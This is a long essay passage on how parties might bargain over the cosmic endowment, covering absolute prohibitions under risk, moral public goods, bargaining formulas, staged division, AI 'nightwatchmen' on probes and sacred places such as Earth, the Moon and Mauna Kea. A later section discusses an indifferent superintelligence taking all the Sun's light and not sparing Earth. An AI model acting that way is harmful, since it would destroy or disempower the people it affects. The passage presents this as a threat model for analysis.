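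Whether an outcome is improbable enough to ignore can depend on how finely one describes it. In Barrington's example, two commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 or 101 people inside, and the chance of hitting each is 0.2%. A rule of ignoring any outcome with a probability below 0.3% would permit Doris to fire but not Boris. Lee-Stronach uses a relative threshold, which excludes an outcome only if it is much less likely than the most likely one. At least one outcome therefore always remains, but Smith points out that a finer description can still push a risk below the threshold.

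Smith therefore proposes to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need special explanation. If one of ten million pills is poisoned and the rest are painkillers, a pill picked at random for your friend is as likely to be poisoned as the drive is to end in a fatal crash. But Smith thinks you may take the drive and may not hand over a pill, because a sober driver in a sound car killing someone on a short trip would need explaining, while picking the poisoned pill at random would not. Describing the outcomes more finely doesn't help Doris here, because if an accident needs no special explanation, specifying which building the missile hit doesn't change that.

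For a prohibitionist, this makes a society's history matter more than the odds. People have tortured each other so often that torture in a new human colony would need no special explanation, so on Smith's account the prohibitionist could not ignore the risk, however small. The prohibitionist might be able to ignore it among beings designed to be incapable of cruelty. But Smith admits that an abnormal outcome can still be quite likely, in which case the theory would let people ignore a large risk, and he finds this troubling.

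Barrington would rather set a limit on how bad an option's expected violations may be, rule out every option that exceeds it, and choose the best of the rest by ordinary standards. This avoids the problem with Boris and Doris, because the total expected violations are nearly the same for both. But someone who thinks that no torture is acceptable may object to a limit that allows some expected torture.

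People who hold only a rule about conduct have other ways to deal with risk. Tenenbaum argues that risk changes what a person is doing. Driving a truck through a field where children often play is a different kind of act from driving through it during the harvest, when children are strictly kept away, and one can judge each without multiplying anything by a probability. Huemer discusses the view that only intended harm is absolutely wrong, since people may know their own intentions even when they can't foresee the results. Neither idea helps someone whose aim is that no torture happens anywhere in the universe, because any torture would defeat that aim, whatever anyone was doing or intending.

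### When some violation is certain

The aim "no torture anywhere, ever" has already failed, because people have been torturing each other on Earth for thousands of years. It may also be failing now in regions nobody from Earth can ever reach. What the aim requires now that it has failed depends on its exact wording.

If the aim of a universe in which no torture ever occurs can only succeed or fail as a whole, it has already failed, because torture has occurred. A party that ranked this aim above everything else would then turn to its lesser goals and bargain over those like anyone else. Few people who oppose torture would accept this reading of their aim.

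Counting violations is more natural. In the dictionary ordering, two deaths score (−2, 0), which is worse than one death. Torture beyond our reach then adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the comparison, so the party would bargain as though only the affectable universe existed. The party is like the doctor who can't rule out killing the patient but still has to choose the safest drug. Comparing totals doesn't work if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely much torture, because the total is then infinite whatever anyone does. The party would have to count only the difference its own choices make.

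A party that aims to raise the minimum level of welfare in the universe has no reason to prefer one treaty to another if the worst-off people live beyond reach, because nobody can help them. What happens here still affects the average, but only slightly if most people live elsewhere. And no treaty can make customs uniform across the universe if there are aliens beyond reach with customs of their own. A person who held one of these aims would probably decide that she had only ever meant the places people can affect, but an agent with a fixed and fully specified aim might be unable to reinterpret it that way.

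Some violations are also practically certain within the region the parties can reach. Huemer gives the example of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Any court that convicts on less than absolute certainty will eventually punish some innocent people, so a strict reading of her view seems to rule out courts. Similarly, no party to a treaty banning torture in billions of galaxies could honestly promise that there will never be a single case. But each party could promise not to torture anyone, to allow inspections, and to stop any torture it finds, and it could keep those promises because they are rules about its own conduct.

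### Moral public goods

Parties with universe-wide aims care what happens in each other's galaxies, so they can also gain a great deal by cooperating. Forethought's 2026 essay on moral public goods (goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons) illustrates this with a numerical example. A million people each own a galaxy and choose between copies of themselves and a shared good. Each owner values copies of herself a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's copies hardly at all.

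If everyone makes copies, each owner gets value only from her own galaxy, which is worth 1,000 to her. If everyone switches to the shared good, she gets 1 from each of a million galaxies, a thousand times as much. Switching benefits the owners only if there are more than a thousand of them, because it takes a thousand galaxies of the shared good to match the value each gets from her own. The gain here is much larger than in a trade between two linear parties, which can at most double what each gets, even if they find a nearly perfect hybrid good.

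But each owner would do slightly better if everyone else switched and she didn't. She would get 999,999 from the others and 1,000 from her own galaxy, which is 999, or about 0.1%, more than if she switched too. If everyone reasons this way, nobody switches. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent negotiators could solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but now thinks that would be surprisingly hard. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and couldn't be asked to pay for it. Taxes would work better, so the essay favours spreading power widely among people who share a government that can tax them.

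A universal ban on torture is a public good, so those who want it benefit even if they don't contribute. Suppose a thousand owners each hold 0.01% of the endowment and want torture banned, but want other things as well. Together they could secure the same ban as a single prohibitionist who holds 10%, but each would rather let the other 999 give up the resources.

Forethought also suggests a way for people who can never meet to cooperate. Some philosophers think you should treat your choice as evidence of what others who reason like you will choose. If there are vast numbers of such agents beyond our reach, your decision to fund the shared good is evidence that they fund it too, and you value it wherever it exists. If you keep your galaxy for yourself, they probably do the same, so you can't expect to take advantage of them. So even a dictator who owned everything within reach might fund the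 shared good. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how similar those distant agents are to us, and Forethought's authors disagree with each other about how large the effect would be.

The thousandfold gain also depends on linear values. Some people seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on each kind of good whatever it costs, so they wouldn't spend more on the shared good if cooperation made it cheaper. People might also agree on something worthless or cruel, and even a good that nearly everyone wants can horrify the rest. If 99% of owners vote to fill every galaxy with happy minds and 1% think most of the universe should stay empty, the tax makes the minority pay for what it abhors. Members of that minority who only wanted some emptiness would have been better off in the fragmented world that Forethought warns against, where they could have kept their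 own galaxies empty.

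## Whether astronomical scale makes the stakes easier to divide

A prize as large as twenty billion galaxies is easier to share than a small one only if the parties can divide it and value the pieces. Even then, they may have to agree on rules that apply to everyone.

The cosmos looks fairly easy to divide physically, because galaxies are already far apart. MacAskill thinks star systems will probably be easier to defend than to conquer, though he isn't confident. An attacker from another galaxy would have to travel for millions of years, and the defender would probably see it coming. The defender could keep moving its resources at random, or surround its star with dust, since even tiny particles cause violent explosions when a spacecraft hits them at close to the speed of light. It could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If MacAskill is right, two groups that own separate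 galaxies would spend much less on guarding them than two religious groups spend on guarding a shrine they share.

The same distances make promises harder to check. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to fill some of his territory with blissful minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the deal for two million years before finding out. Scale therefore favours deals in which each side keeps its own territory over deals in which each does something for the other.

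### The same split at any size

Theorists often predict the terms of a deal with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Each side measures its gain against what it expects if the talks fail. If the parties are alike in every respect, they get equal amounts, as in *Thermodynamic selection* (2022), which applies the solution to a physical model of competing agents.

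Let R be the total amount of resources and x the fraction that A gets, which leaves 1 − x for B. Suppose that each party's satisfaction is a power of the amount it receives:

- A's satisfaction is (xR)^a, which equals R^a × x^a.
- B's satisfaction is ((1 − x)R)^b, which equals R^b × (1 − x)^b.

A party with an exponent of 1 values resources linearly, while one with an exponent of 1/2 has diminishing returns and needs four times the resources to be twice as satisfied.

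If both parties get nothing when the talks fail, the product of their gains is R^(a+b) × x^a × (1 − x)^b. The factor R^(a+b) is the same for every division, so the product is largest at x = a/(a + b) regardless of R. A party with linear utility therefore gets two thirds of the total when bargaining with one that has square-root utility, whether they are dividing a field or the whole cosmic endowment.

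The size also cancels out if the alternative is a war that A wins with probability p and that destroys a fraction d of the resources. A's expected utility from fighting is p × ((1 − d)R)^a, so R^a is again a common factor. With even odds and a fifth of the resources lost, the linear party gets about 62% and the square-root party about 38%, at any scale. This doesn't depend on Nash's formula, since the smallest share A would accept instead of fighting is p^(1/a) × (1 − d), which doesn't include R.

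Scale does matter for some other kinds of value. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses Nash's solution to study trade between two value systems with equal resources. It finds larger gains when satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources than when it grows with the square root, because logarithmic returns diminish faster. The table below shows what each of four parties would get from a linear party if neither side gets anything without a deal. The logarithmic party's satisfaction is ln(1 + g), where g is its number of galaxies, and the sated party wants only one galaxy.

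| Party bargaining with a linear party | Gets out of 20 galaxies | Gets out of 20 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 (50%) | 10 billion (50%) |
| Square root | 6.7 (33%) | 6.7 billion (33%) |
| Logarithmic | 6.1 (30%) | 920 million (4.6%) |
| Sated at one galaxy | 1 (5%) | 1 (one part in 20 billion) |

A party that is sated at a fixed amount s needs only a fraction s/R of the total R, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as R grows. This is the best argument that scale makes division easier, and it doesn't assume that anyone is generous. Forethought therefore concludes that we should aim to give easily satisfied views the small fraction they need.

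The share of resources needed to satisfy such parties also depends on how many of them there are. If eight billion people were each satisfied with one star, they would need less than a hundred-billionth of the stars in Ord's lowest estimate. If each wanted a galaxy, they would need 40% of the galaxies. And if people could copy themselves and every copy had a claim, the number of claimants might grow as fast as the resources.

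The argument also doesn't help with things that don't increase with the number of galaxies. There is only one Earth, and an offer to spoil only one galaxy is no concession to someone who is as offended by one spoiled galaxy as by a billion.

### Many lotteries instead of one

Suppose two faiths each refuse to share a galaxy with the other, and they can't agree on which galaxies are worth more. They could draw lots for each galaxy. If one faith has a 60% chance in every draw, it can expect to win 12 billion of the 20 billion galaxies. The standard deviation, or how far chance typically moves the result, is √(20 billion × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 69,000 galaxies. That is less than a thousandth of one percent of the total, so the lotteries amount to a 60–40 split.

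The main problem with Powell's single lottery is that the loser gets nothing and has a reason to attack. Dividing the prize into many lots and drawing for each one separately solves this. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, both sides prefer peace as long as A holds between 48% and 68% of it. With 100 equally valuable lots, there is about a 5% chance that the draws leave A outside that range. With 1,000 lots, the chance is less than one in a million.

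The averaging doesn't help everyone. A party with increasing returns would still prefer a single draw for everything. A party that needs nine tenths of the endowment would almost certainly get nothing it wants from billions of separate draws. A single shrine allows only one draw, unless the faiths take turns.

### Whether a larger prize is more worth fighting for

If satisfaction is a power function of resources, a percentage point of the endowment matters no more in a large universe than in a small one. One percent is 200 million galaxies, and a negotiator might hesitate to give up so many over a rounding error, but each of the other 99 percentage points is just as large.

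A larger prize can still make war more tempting if the damage doesn't grow with it. By Ord's figures, delaying the first launch by a century would lose about one part in 50 million of the endowment. If a war on Earth caused that delay but no other lasting damage to the prize, the bargaining range for two parties who value resources linearly would be about two millionths of a percentage point wide. Both would prefer some deal to fighting only if they agreed almost perfectly about who would win. If each overestimated its own chances by one percentage point, no deal would satisfy both.

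This may be the most serious way scale could make bargaining harder, but it requires a war that leaves nearly all of the prize intact. A war with a 5% chance of wiping out both sides, leaving nobody to use the galaxies, would waste an expected 5% of the prize at any scale. A race into space could also be wasteful. Forethought's essay on the nightwatchman describes groups that burn much of the energy they find so they can launch more and faster probes and claim more stars. The essay leaves the size of this loss uncertain, but the loss would grow with the territory the groups raced through.

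The temptation is also weaker for people who want to go on living regardless of what happens to distant galaxies, because they might die in the war, which would be a much greater loss to them than a century's delay.

### How wealth changes the terms

Someone who wants only one galaxy is easy to satisfy, but most people have several wants, and as they get richer, the wants that level off most slowly come to dominate their spending. An example in Forethought's essay on moral public goods shows how this could affect a bargain. A person spends x dollars on ordinary comforts and y dollars on simulations of herself, and her satisfaction is √x + 0.025y. (The essay also gives her a very weak interest in a shared good, which makes no difference here.) An extra dollar of comforts adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. She therefore spends her first $400 on comforts and everything after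 that on simulations.

Now offer her a choice between a certain sum and a coin toss for a whole prize:

- If she has nothing and the prize is $1,000, she will take any sum above about $306.
- If she has nothing and the prize is $10,000, she wants at least $4,800.
- If she already has $400 and the prize is $1,000, she wants at least $500.

Her values are the same in all three cases. When the prize is small and she is poor, she cares mostly about securing some comforts, so she settles for less than a third. With a larger prize, comforts are only a small part of what she could buy, so she demands nearly half. If her comforts are already secured, she demands half even of the small prize.

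The dollar amounts are invented, but preferences shaped like hers are fairly ordinary, and they limit the s/R argument. If each further galaxy is worth some fixed amount to its owner, even a weak linear want will dominate when there are enough galaxies. If she cares only about the fraction of all galaxies that she owns, a larger universe doesn't strengthen the linear want, though securing her comforts first still does.

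This is also why Forethought thinks the timing of a bargain matters. People whose comforts are already secure have only their linear wants left to bargain over. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that people who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more, and so end up owning more. They may also be the people with the most use for distant galaxies. If so, a late bargain would include more parties with linear wants, and those parties would have more power.

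Even the wish to stay alive might be linear in resources. The post *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* points out that 1,000 galaxies contain roughly 1,000 times as much usable energy as one, so they could support about 1,000 times as many years of life. It describes unequal shares as condemning poorer people to die 1,000 times sooner. But an owner of one galaxy would still live for an extraordinarily long time, and I doubt many people today have a settled view about the difference.

 

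### A division with no later round

A drawback of bargaining early is that the parties know very little about what they are dividing. The Effective Altruism Forum post *carving up the future* compares this to the 1494 treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world. The two countries finished negotiating within 15 months of Columbus's return, without maps or agreement that he had found a new continent, and Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of where the dividing line fell.

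MacAskill argues that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A party that would lose out in a permanent division has more reason to hold out for better terms than one that will get another chance. Two faiths that draw lots every year for the use of a shrine, for example, can tolerate a loss because there will be another draw.

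Expecting a permanent division could also make people behave worse before it happens. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* warns that if everyone expects to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they will take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that might delay their gains.

But the parties could allocate resources in stages. The post discusses a proposal to hand them out in tenths, the first immediately, the second after a hundred years and the third after a thousand, with the rest to follow later. It also suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light years now, which would cover a small part of the Milky Way. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. By Ord's figures, waiting a thousand years would lose only about one part in five million of the endowment.

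Dividing the galaxies in stages therefore loses only a small share of them. The harder problem is stopping the winners of the first round from using their gains to win later rounds. According to the post, later rounds would need some adjustment for this, and its author suggests in the comments that clones could count as one claimant. Dividing in stages also gives up part of the advantage of bargaining while people are still poor, though a first round that guaranteed everyone a comfortable life would preserve much of it.

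### Decisions that bind everyone

Some activities could harm other galaxies even if nobody crossed a border. The worst physical example in Forethought's essay on the nightwatchman is vacuum decay, a speculative process that would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. It may be impossible to trigger, but if it is possible, having more galaxies increases the danger. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, we should expect about 20 disasters, and nobody could punish the culprits afterwards.

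Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman". The idea appears briefly in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony, enforce a short universal code, and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself. The parties would have to agree on the first version of that code before the first launch, although they could allow later amendments.

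A decision that applies to everyone can still be open to compromise. If one side wants to launch in 10 years and another in 1,000, they can choose a date in between. They can do the same with a tax rate. A legal code has many clauses, so each side can insist on those it cares about most and give way on others. They can also combine methods of allocation, such as auctioning some galaxies and distributing the rest equally. A ban on triggering vacuum decay should be easy to agree on, since almost every value system depends on the universe continuing to exist.

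It is harder to compromise on whether to have the nightwatchmen at all. Someone who holds self-government sacred would object to a machine that nobody can overrule in every star system where it operates. Someone worried about vacuum decay may find even one unguarded system unacceptable. Exempting half the galaxies would satisfy neither. Forethought accepts that the scheme conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy, and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the narrow code. Identical machines could also share a fault, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed.

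The parties might be able to compromise over time instead. Once the expansion of space has carried galaxies too far apart for anything to pass between them, vacuum decay in one can no longer reach the others, and the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But a party that wants no torture anywhere would object to switching them off, because people could still be tortured in a galaxy nobody else can reach.

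## Earth and the places of human origin as sacred sites

Earth has no substitute for people who value it because their ancestors lived there, or because they believe God promised them a part of it, whereas distant galaxies are usually interchangeable. In the 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia*, Cleo Nardo argues that this difference may make the cosmos easier to divide, because the people who want Earth mostly don't want billions of galaxies, and those who want billions of galaxies mostly don't need Earth.

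Nardo distinguishes ordinary values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, from exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Ordinary values mostly concern places near Earth and the near future. Satisfying exotic ones takes a great deal of matter and time, but it can be done anywhere. So Nardo pictures the universe as an onion, with life getting stranger in each shell further out from Earth. On Earth, people would live much as they do now, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. The outermost shell might hold nothing we would recognise as a person.

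In Nardo's example, one side values the whole nearby region at 100 and everything beyond it at 1, and the other side's values are reversed. If they split both regions evenly, each side gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. An even chance of winning everything is also worth 50.5 to each side. If each side instead takes the whole of the region it prefers, each gets 100, almost twice as much.

Nardo gives such a future about a 5% chance, the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that ordinary and exotic values have comparable influence at that point, 45% that they want different resources, and 30% that the arrangement lasts. In the discussion under the essay, Nardo gives 5 to 10% and concedes an exception. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if somebody destroyed the al-Aqsa mosque to make room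 for it. Nardo also has no good answer for someone whose only wish is that no suffering exists on Earth, but thinks such people are rare.

To see the problem in these cases, suppose both sides in the example value the nearby region at 100 and the distant one at 1. Their satisfactions then add up to 101 however they divide the regions, so they gain nothing overall by specialising. A side that gave up its half of the nearby region in exchange for every distant galaxy would end up with 1, instead of the 50.5 it would get from an equal share of both. The proposal therefore depends on whether several parties want Earth itself and want incompatible things from it.

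### Earth, the Apollo sites and the Sun

Hassner argues that a holy place is hard to divide when its claimants see it as one whole, agree where its edges are and accept no substitute. Earth clearly meets the last condition for anyone who cares about its history, but it doesn't obviously meet the other two. Nearly 200 states already share its surface, and few people think borders make the planet worthless. The atmosphere is harder to divide, since one party can't have a colder climate while its neighbour keeps the present one.

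Earth's boundary is also less clear than it seems, because keeping the planet as it is depends on things beyond it. Earth needs sunlight, and its tides would be much weaker if somebody dismantled the Moon. Some people would also miss the night sky. A claim to Earth could therefore grow into a claim to much of the solar system.

It is hard to say what an Apollo landing site consists of. California and New Mexico have listed as historic 106 artifacts that the first astronauts left behind, but National Geographic notes that the listings exclude the ground and the footprints. In 2011 NASA asked other spacefarers not to land within 2 km of the Apollo landers, according to Payload's *Lunar • Polaris*. Six circles of that radius would cover about 75 square kilometres, or two millionths of the Moon's surface. The site could therefore be a collection of objects, the ground with its footprints, or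 a small reserve, and a rival who disputed one of these might accept another.

The Sun is the easiest of the three to divide among people who only want to use it. *On eating the sun* (2025), a LessWrong post, treats it as raw material for computers, because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. Someone who wants matter can take part of a star, or a different star, though the next nearest is 4.25 light years away. Less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so people who want daylight here can let others collect the rest. But neither arrangement would satisfy a person who thought the Sun itself was sacred.

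Protecting the Sun could also conflict with protecting Earth. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in roughly a billion years it will make Earth too hot for most life unless somebody moves the planet, shades it or alters the Sun.

### What people might want from Earth

At least five claims on the planet seem possible:

- Keep it much as it is, so that people can go on living there in ordinary bodies.
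- Restore wild nature over most of it.
- End the suffering of wild animals, which would mean managing or replacing most ecosystems.
- Fulfil a religious promise about a particular place.
- Use its matter for something else, such as computers.

Some of these claims to Earth can coexist. People who want cities and people who want wilderness could divide the surface. Most religious promises concern small areas, so they conflict mainly with other faiths' claims to the same places. Anyone who wants Earth's matter threatens all the other claimants, but is also the easiest to compensate, because a dead planet in another system would do just as well.

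Ecologists who want to restore wild nature and people who want to end the suffering in it abhor each other's ideals, so no division of territory can fully satisfy both. Nardo's partial answer is that people who worry about wild animals usually care how many of them suffer, so they should care far more about billions of galaxies than about one planet. They might leave Earth's forests alone if the ecologists promised never to create wild animals anywhere else.

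An ecologist who thinks that only Earth's forests are real wilderness would give up little in that deal. One who would be just as happy with a new forest on another planet would give up much more, because she would lose all the forests she might have planted. So a claimant who refuses substitutes can be easier to satisfy, as long as nobody else insists on having the same original.

Even the claim to keep Earth as it is may exclude people. One reader asked Nardo whether those who wanted to live for ever, or in mechanical bodies, would have to leave. Nardo thought that a plausible bargain if ordinary people didn't want immortal robots as neighbours. Another reader objected that this could send away someone who wanted to be a cyborg but also cared deeply about living near the historical Earth.

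There is little evidence about how many people hold each of these views. The surveys of protected values asked about forests, species and homelands. One commenter on *On eating the sun* expects that the vast majority of people will probably want to stay on Earth in their physical bodies. That may well be right, but someone who wants to stay might still accept some offers to leave.

### Heritage and burial on the Moon

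Current disputes about the Moon show how people negotiate over places that nobody owns. The U.S. Congress' *One Small Step to Protect Human Heritage in Space Act* (2020) called the lunar landing sites "of outstanding universal value to humanity". According to Astronomy's *Neil Armstrong's bootprint (and other lunar artifacts) are now protected*, this was the first such law any country had passed about a site off Earth, and the wording comes from the World Heritage Convention.

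The law requires NASA to write its 2011 guidelines into contracts and partnerships for lunar work. NASA's head can waive them for an individual project, but only if they would unduly hinder an activity of significant historical, archaeological, anthropological, scientific or engineering value. Profit isn't on the list, so in the psychologists' terms, Congress allowed a tragic tradeoff between heritage and knowledge but not a taboo one between heritage and money.

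The law doesn't apply to foreign missions or companies that don't work with NASA. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for lunar exploration, also cover heritage, but they aren't binding. Federal officials have refused to make the first landing site a National Historic Landmark because other countries might take that as a claim to the Moon. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States still owns the hardware it left there, but no state can own the ground, and every state has free access to it.

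This division of rights has worked so far, though almost no one has been able to test it, and it may be weakening. *Return to the Moon* (2026) reports that NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, spoke in terms of claiming lunar territory, and warns that other nations may abandon multilateral rules if a leading space power talks this way. The Senate confirmed Duffy's successor, Jared Isaacman, in December 2025, and in January 2026 it was still unclear which view NASA would adopt.

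The Navajo consider the whole Moon sacred. In the late 1990s, a NASA probe carried some of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker's ashes there. The Navajo Nation protested, and NASA apologised and promised to consult the Navajo before any similar mission. In December 2023 the Navajo Nation's president, Buu Nygren, learned that a commercial lander would carry remains for two space-burial companies, Celestis and Elysium Space, and asked for a delay. NASA replied that it had no control over private payloads, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Biden Administration to Consult with Navajo About Human Remains on the Moon*, and the chairman of Celestis called the service a celebration, not a desecration. The rocket took off as planned on 8 January 2024, but the lander never reached the Moon.

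A month later, Nygren met NASA's administrator in Washington. The Navajo Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren, Navajo Council Speaker Crystalyne Curley urge protection* reports that NASA was willing to review its policies but would not make a firm commitment before a legal review. Celestis has continued to sell flights. Space.com's *Celestis books Stoke Space rocket for 2nd-ever deep space memorial flight* reports plans for a launch in late 2026 that would go beyond the Moon.

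These two claims look almost compatible. The Navajo Nation doesn't oppose exploration and hasn't asked to own the Moon or keep others off it. It asks only that no human remains be placed anywhere on the surface, writing in its *Statement on human remains to be sent to moon* that "the moon is not a place for human remains". Families who want a burial in space can have one elsewhere, though some may have wanted the Moon so that they could look up at it.

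The prohibition will be more of a burden if people ever settle there, because some of them will die there. It also conflicts with the principle that everyone is free to use space, which the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon called fundamental in Scientific American. A government that accepted this exception would have to decide how to handle the next request for one.

### Telescopes on Mauna Kea

Many Native Hawaiians hold the summit of the volcano Mauna Kea sacred, and astronomers prize it for its clear, dry air. Construction of the Thirty Meter Telescope has been stalled since 2019, when thousands of protesters blocked it. In July 2026 Spain offered up to 1 billion euros, 600 million of it in loans, to bring the telescope to La Palma in the Canary Islands. Dayton (2026) reports in *TMT Doubles Down On Mauna Kea, Declines Spain's $1B Proposal* that the project turned the offer down and that its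 preferred site is still Mauna Kea.

The astronomers said they refused because the partners couldn't agree on the financing, so the refusal is little evidence of what they think of La Palma or of whether they also regard the mountain as irreplaceable.

On 19 November 2026 the University of Hawaii's regents tried a different compromise, amending the summit's master plan to favour reusing old observatory sites over building on undisturbed land. They kept a limit of nine working observatories by the end of 2033. A separate state authority, whose framework calls for "the coexistence of users", will take over stewardship by December 2029, according to UH News' *UH regents amend Maunakea Master Plan to prioritize reuse of observatory sites* (2026). The university has also agreed to suspend the telescope's rent because the project still has no sustained access to its land.

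Reusing a site should satisfy people who object to breaking new ground, but it offers nothing to those who think the summit already has too many telescopes or that the university had no right to lease it. Dayton (2026), in *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents' Vote*, warns that the decision could set off more protests, and the reaction should show which objection is more common. The telescope's backers also still need funding.

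### Is Earth too cheap to fight over?

Mauna Kea is valuable to both sides. Earth might seem different, because a party that wants billions of galaxies would hardly notice the loss of one planet. By Ord's figures, each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the endowment, while one star is at most one part in 10^21, so giving up the solar system forever would lose less than delaying the first launch by a thousandth of a second. Doing without the Sun's matter might delay the launch by much more than that, but even a few years' delay would matter little unless a rival were racing to get there first.

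Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks a superintelligence that doesn't care about people wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take very little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that Earth gets its usual light would reduce the energy the AI collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10^-10. He compares this to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is the same fraction. Arnault can easily afford to give you $77, but he won't unless he has some reason to want to.

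Trade doesn't solve the problem either. Comparative advantage, the principle that even an unproductive country can gain by trading with a more productive one, assumes that both will continue to exist. It didn't save horses from slaughter after cars arrived. People would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky also doubts that the AI would be satisfied with less than all of the light. If it has many goals, more energy would probably always help with at least one of them, and even a lazy AI might build a less lazy one to do its work.

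One reader replied that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by another reader's estimate, and cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care about us a little. An AI that cared that much could spare Earth's sunlight by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky answers that Earth would then be spared because the AI cared about us, and that the size of the solar system would have almost nothing to do with it. If Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money long before he was likely to reach any particular one.

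Another reader thought the comparison with a gift was unfair, because people would be asking to keep something they already have. This seems right about human beings. Somebody who would never send a stranger $77 might still think it wrong to steal $77 from her. But the objection assumes that the AI has some respect for existing possession. An AI without any would lose exactly as much by leaving the light alone as by giving it away.

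Readers who accepted that an AI might care slightly about people raised a further problem, which bears more directly on sacred places. An AI that cares only a little may not be willing to leave the planet intact or build artificial habitats for everyone. Storing people's minds on a computer would take far fewer resources. By Yudkowsky's figures, even keeping eight billion people alive in their own bodies takes only about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An agent that wanted to save people but had no interest in Earth could do so with a tiny fraction of the resources needed to save both.

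A superintelligence might also have a strategic reason to spare us. If it expects to meet other superintelligences, it might want to show them that it doesn't betray those who helped it, and preserving humanity would take few resources. But another reader replied that an agent that is kind to those who can't retaliate may look easy to exploit. We have no evidence about which conclusion other superintelligences would draw.

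Yudkowsky seems right that Earth isn't protected just because sparing it would mean giving up very little, but this does mean that a very small amount of goodwill or bargaining power can be enough. Most human parties who want distant galaxies would have some attachment to Earth, or at least need its inhabitants' consent to some degree, so the planet is probably safe from them, though much less safe from an indifferent agent that nobody can resist.

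Earth's tiny share of cosmic resources does not make it easier to bargain with someone who wants Earth in particular. The Temple Mount covers about 15 hectares, or three ten-billionths of Earth's surface. That fraction is slightly smaller than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, yet the claimants still consider the site worth disputing.

### Replicas, shared custody and turns

With a galaxy's resources, people could build as many copies of Earth as they liked. A replica would satisfy someone who values what Earth is like, including its forests, its coastlines or a familiar way of life, but not someone who values Earth for what happened there. Copies of the Apollo footprints would be easy to make but would have no historical value. The Navajo regard the Moon as a deity, so a second Moon would hardly settle their objection either.

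For people who want to end suffering in nature, replicas of Earth add to the problem, because each faithful copy contains another planet of suffering animals. A replica whose animals felt no pain might be acceptable to them, but an ecologist could reasonably deny that it was wild.

Because a perfect copy of Earth would be indistinguishable from the original, two claimants might each be given a planet without learning which was the real one. This would work like Powell's lottery, except that the loser would never know it had lost and so would have no reason to attack. The claimants could probably tell from the stars which planet they had, though, and a believer might think that agreeing to the shuffle was itself a betrayal.

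People could also copy themselves instead of the planet. A reader of Nardo's essay imagines everyone staying on Earth and also having millions of copies in space. People might then agree to live as traditional humans on Earth, since the restriction would affect only a tiny fraction of each person's lives. The cyborg who wants to be near the historical Earth would be satisfied only if she doesn't mind that her copy there is not a cyborg.

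Layered rights look more promising when claimants want different powers over the same place. Residents could own land while faiths held permanent rights to particular sites, ecologists could veto new building in the forests, and outsiders could collect the sunlight that misses Earth. The law of the Moon already allows ownership of objects placed there but not of the ground, and the Navajo request would add a rule against leaving human remains. But layering can't satisfy a party that insists on final authority, or one that wants no suffering anywhere on the planet.

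Under shared custody, the stronger side can revise the terms, as Hebron illustrates. A council on Earth might face neighbours with the resources of whole galaxies, so it would need guarantees made before the two sides became so unequal and backed by something more reliable than goodwill.

Taking turns with a place works only if each party leaves it fit for the next. Someone who wants to dismantle Earth would therefore have to go last, and people who want it kept forever would never agree to a date for the handover. Nardo considers giving ordinary values the whole universe for the first million years and exotic values everything after that, but prefers dividing it by region, partly because Earth would otherwise pass to exotic values at the deadline.

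People who want Earth left wild and untouched might agree to an end date for its protection, if they also object to interfering with the Sun. The brightening Sun will end most life on Earth in about a billion years anyway, and a patient party that wanted only the planet's matter could wait until then and lose almost nothing.

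## Refusing to negotiate as a chosen strategy

People who want Earth kept as it is could expect good terms if everyone else could see that they were unable to accept anything less. This gives people who could accept less a reason to make themselves unable to do so.

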